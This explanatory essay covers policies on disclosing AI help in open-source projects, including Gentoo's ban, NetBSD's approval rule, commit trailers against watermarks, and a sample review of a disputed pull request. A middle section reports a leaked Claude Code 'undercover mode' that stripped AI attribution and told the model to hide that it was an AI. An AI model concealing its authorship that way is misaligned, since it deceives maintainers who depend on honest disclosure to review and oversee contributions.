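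The winning proposal beat each of the others in a direct comparison. It beat its closest rival, which would have asked contributors to disclose substantial AI help, by 203 votes to 148. A stricter proposal would have made disclosure of any use mandatory and treated violations as a disciplinary matter. Voters preferred no resolution to that one by 230 to 176. A complete ban needed a three-to-one majority but got 144 votes in favor and 257 against. Its supporters admitted that enforcement "could be a challenge" and said they would rely on the community's good faith.

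Gentoo, another Linux distribution, relies on good faith too. In April 2024, its council unanimously banned contributions made with the help of language-processing AI (Górny 2024, *AI policy approved*). heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists Górny's reasons: copyright, ethical concerns such as wasted energy, and doubts that every contributor would catch a model's plausible nonsense. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without these problems. Gentoo can still package software that other people wrote with AI.

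NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, is concerned more narrowly with whether code was copied. Its guidelines already told developers to ask the author of any outside code whether they had copied it, and a model can't reliably answer that. In May 2024 a developer reported in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) that the project had extended the rule to generated code. NetBSD presumes such code is "tainted" and requires prior written approval from the core team, which leads the project. A developer who objects to a commit must first ask the person who made it to undo it, and can go to the core team if the two don't agree.

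### Claude Code's undercover mode

All of these rules assume that contributors can see what their tools record and will report it honestly. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, revealing that it had built a version for its own employees that hid AI use from public repositories. A spokesperson told Axios (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026) that human error in packaging a release caused the leak, not a security breach.

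The source code included an "undercover mode", which came on automatically unless the repository was on a list of roughly twenty to thirty private ones. Employees could force it on but not off. The mode removed the Co-Authored-By trailer and the pull-request footer, and kept the model's name out of the system prompt. Instructions quoted by the Hacker News commenter mzajc also told the model not to include "any mention that you are an AI" in commit messages. Anthropic's build process removed the mode from the customer version.

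Anthropic's clearest explanation is a comment at the top of the leaked file, reproduced in *source dump of claude code*. It gives the purpose as preventing leaks of internal model codenames, project names and other company information. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may also have helped Anthropic test advanced models. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that critics pointed to an instruction to write messages "as a human developer would" and accused Anthropic of having its AI impersonate people, while others thought the file was mostly about codenames.

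The risk of leaking codenames doesn't explain why the mode removed every sign of AI. That risk was real, because a name that reaches a public repository is very hard to take back, but a line reading "Assisted-by: LLM" would have revealed no codename. Claude Code could also already substitute a public model name when it did not recognize the model, so Anthropic could have credited the AI without revealing the codename.

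The source shows how Anthropic designed the tool, but not how many public commits it affected or whether employees disclosed their use of it in other ways. In a project that required disclosure, an employee would have had to add the line by hand. In Gentoo, the contribution would have broken the rules with or without that line.

### Open records and watermarks compared

| | Open record | Statistical watermark |
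|---|---|---|
| Precision per line | Exact if generated and handwritten code are in separate commits | Poor, because a test needs many tokens |
| Survival of copying | Lost when someone pastes the code elsewhere | Stays with the copied words, though a short extract is hard to test |
| Cost | A few seconds per commit, more for detailed logs | No work for the developer, but a provider has to run the mark and detector |
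| Privacy | Publicly links a person to a tool, and prompts may be confidential | Hidden from the public, but a key holder can test code without asking |
| A dishonest contributor | Can leave out the record | Can rewrite the code or use an unmarked model |
| Auditing | Anyone can read and count the records, but not confirm them | Only people with detector access can test, and they need its error rates |

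Git's blame command lists the commit that last changed each line. If Ana commits the generated function and her own tests separately, a reviewer can use blame to tell them apart. Reformatting the code later can make blame list a different commit for those lines, but the original commit is still in the history.

As mattvsts points out, people can also falsify an open record by putting an AI label on code they wrote themselves. A watermark makes that slightly harder, since they would have to run the code through the model.

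Commit trailers and watermarks fail in different circumstances, so one can sometimes compensate for the other. Undercover mode removed trailers, but it would not by itself have removed a watermark in the code. A trailer can record AI use in a one-line fix, where no watermark test could detect it. For everyday review, though, the trailer is more useful, because the reviewer can read it at once and ask the contributor about it.

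### A procedure, and one disputed pull request

A maintainer should settle how to use this evidence before a dispute begins. Suppose a small open-source project for managing customer records adopts these rules:

1. **Purpose.** The project wants to know which parts of a change need closer review. It does not ban AI or count AI-written lines.
2. **Record.** The pull-request form asks what a model wrote, translated or substantially rewrote. Reviewers read the answer there, so the project doesn't require a trailer. If it wanted to trace faulty models years later, it would need the model's name in the commit.
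3. **Invisible characters.** An automatic check rejects unexpected ones, with exceptions for files that need them, such as Persian translations. The contributor has to clean up the file, but the project does not treat the character as evidence of AI use.
4. **Watermark tests.** A positive result can prompt a private question. By itself, it can't justify a rejection, a ban or a public accusation. A negative result does not prove that the contributor worked without AI.
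5. **Reply.** The contributor gets the tested text, the result and any known error rate, and has two weeks to answer. A maintainer who did not raise the complaint makes the decision.

Tomás, a new contributor, submits the merge function with tests and a 600-word README. He answers on the form that he used no AI. The automatic check finds a zero-width space in a test string. He had copied the string from a web page, so he retypes it and the check passes.

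A reviewer at a university has access to Claude's detector. She thinks the README sounds like Claude and tests it along with the function. The README tests positive and the function tests negative. She wants to close the pull request because Tomás lied on the form.

Under the fourth rule, she has to ask him first. A false alarm is possible, especially if few of the project's contributors use Claude, and even a correct result would not show what Claude had done. Tomás replies that he wrote the README in Portuguese and asked Claude to translate it. He had thought the question was only about code. He sends the Portuguese draft.

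His explanation fits the test, since Claude chooses all the words when it translates. The draft could also be a later translation of an English text that Claude wrote, and the project has no good way to rule that out. It doesn't need to, because the form is meant to direct the review, and someone should check the README either way. A second maintainer asks Tomás to correct the form and finds a Portuguese speaker to compare the two versions. She also rewords the question to mention documentation. The kernel's guidelines are a useful model here because they count a translated commit message as generated content but exempt spelling corrections and the mechanical renaming of variables.

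The negative result is inconclusive, so the maintainer reviews the function like any other code. She asks Tomás what happens if two records for the same customer have the same update time. He explains that the function keeps the first one, because it replaces a record only when the new one is later, and he adds a test for this case. She accepts the pull request.

If Tomás had been unable to explain the function, she could have rejected it for that reason, whether a person or an AI had written it. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers reject work without a detailed review if its submitter can't defend it. But in a project with Gentoo's rule, the translated README would itself have been a violation. The detector's result would then have mattered much more to Tomás, and so would his chance to see and answer it.
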